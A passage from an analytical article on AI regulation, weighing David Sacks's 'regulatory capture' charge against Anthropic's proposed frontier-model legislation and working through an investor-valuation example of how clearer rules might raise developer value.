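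Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules like that. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wants frontier labs to face compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, the government to be able to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sacks repeated his charge, calling the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

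The counterargument is that the plan would also bind Anthropic. The company expects to grow by using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the proposed wait would slow that development. Officials could also block Anthropic's own training runs, and it is strange for Anthropic to offer that power to a government that had switched off the company's best models five months earlier.

But a company can still benefit from a rule it wrote that also restricts it. If Anthropic were ahead and everyone had to wait 75 days at each step, it would grow more slowly but might keep its lead for longer. That would depend largely on whether companies that were catching up also had to wait when they reached a level the leader had passed months before. Sacks would have a point if they did. Otherwise, rivals could catch up while Anthropic waited, and Anthropic would be asking for a rule that put it at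 a disadvantage.

Trump disagrees with Sacks about how regulation would affect the big developers. Huamani reported that Trump asked in September why they would call for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks regulation would entrench them, and the same rules can't do both. The June settlement gives Sacks's view some support, because Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging jailbreaks, which smaller competitors will have to follow.

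Rules might also raise every developer's value by making the government more predictable. Suppose investors see a 2% chance each year that officials will close the hypothetical company that expects to earn $10 billion a year forever, without warning. If they require a 10% return, they would value it at about $82 billion. A clear law that took 5% of its profits but cut the yearly chance of closure to 0.2% would raise that value to about $93 billion. The law could take up to about a sixth of profits before shareholders were worse off than without it.

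Shen's tentative finding that investors want extra return for bearing policy uncertainty suggests the same thing. Axios' *AI+ Government* blamed the administration's case-by-case interventions, made without clear rules, for major uncertainty in the industry. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic asked for something closer to the hypothetical law. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

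This argument works only if investors expect officials to intervene anyway. If investors thought the government would leave developers alone, a new law would only add costs. A law can also be clear but harsh, like Sanders's ban, which would leave no doubt about what developers may not build. Nobody can yet tell from investors' trading whether they would welcome clearer rules, because the administration still hasn't published the rules it uses.
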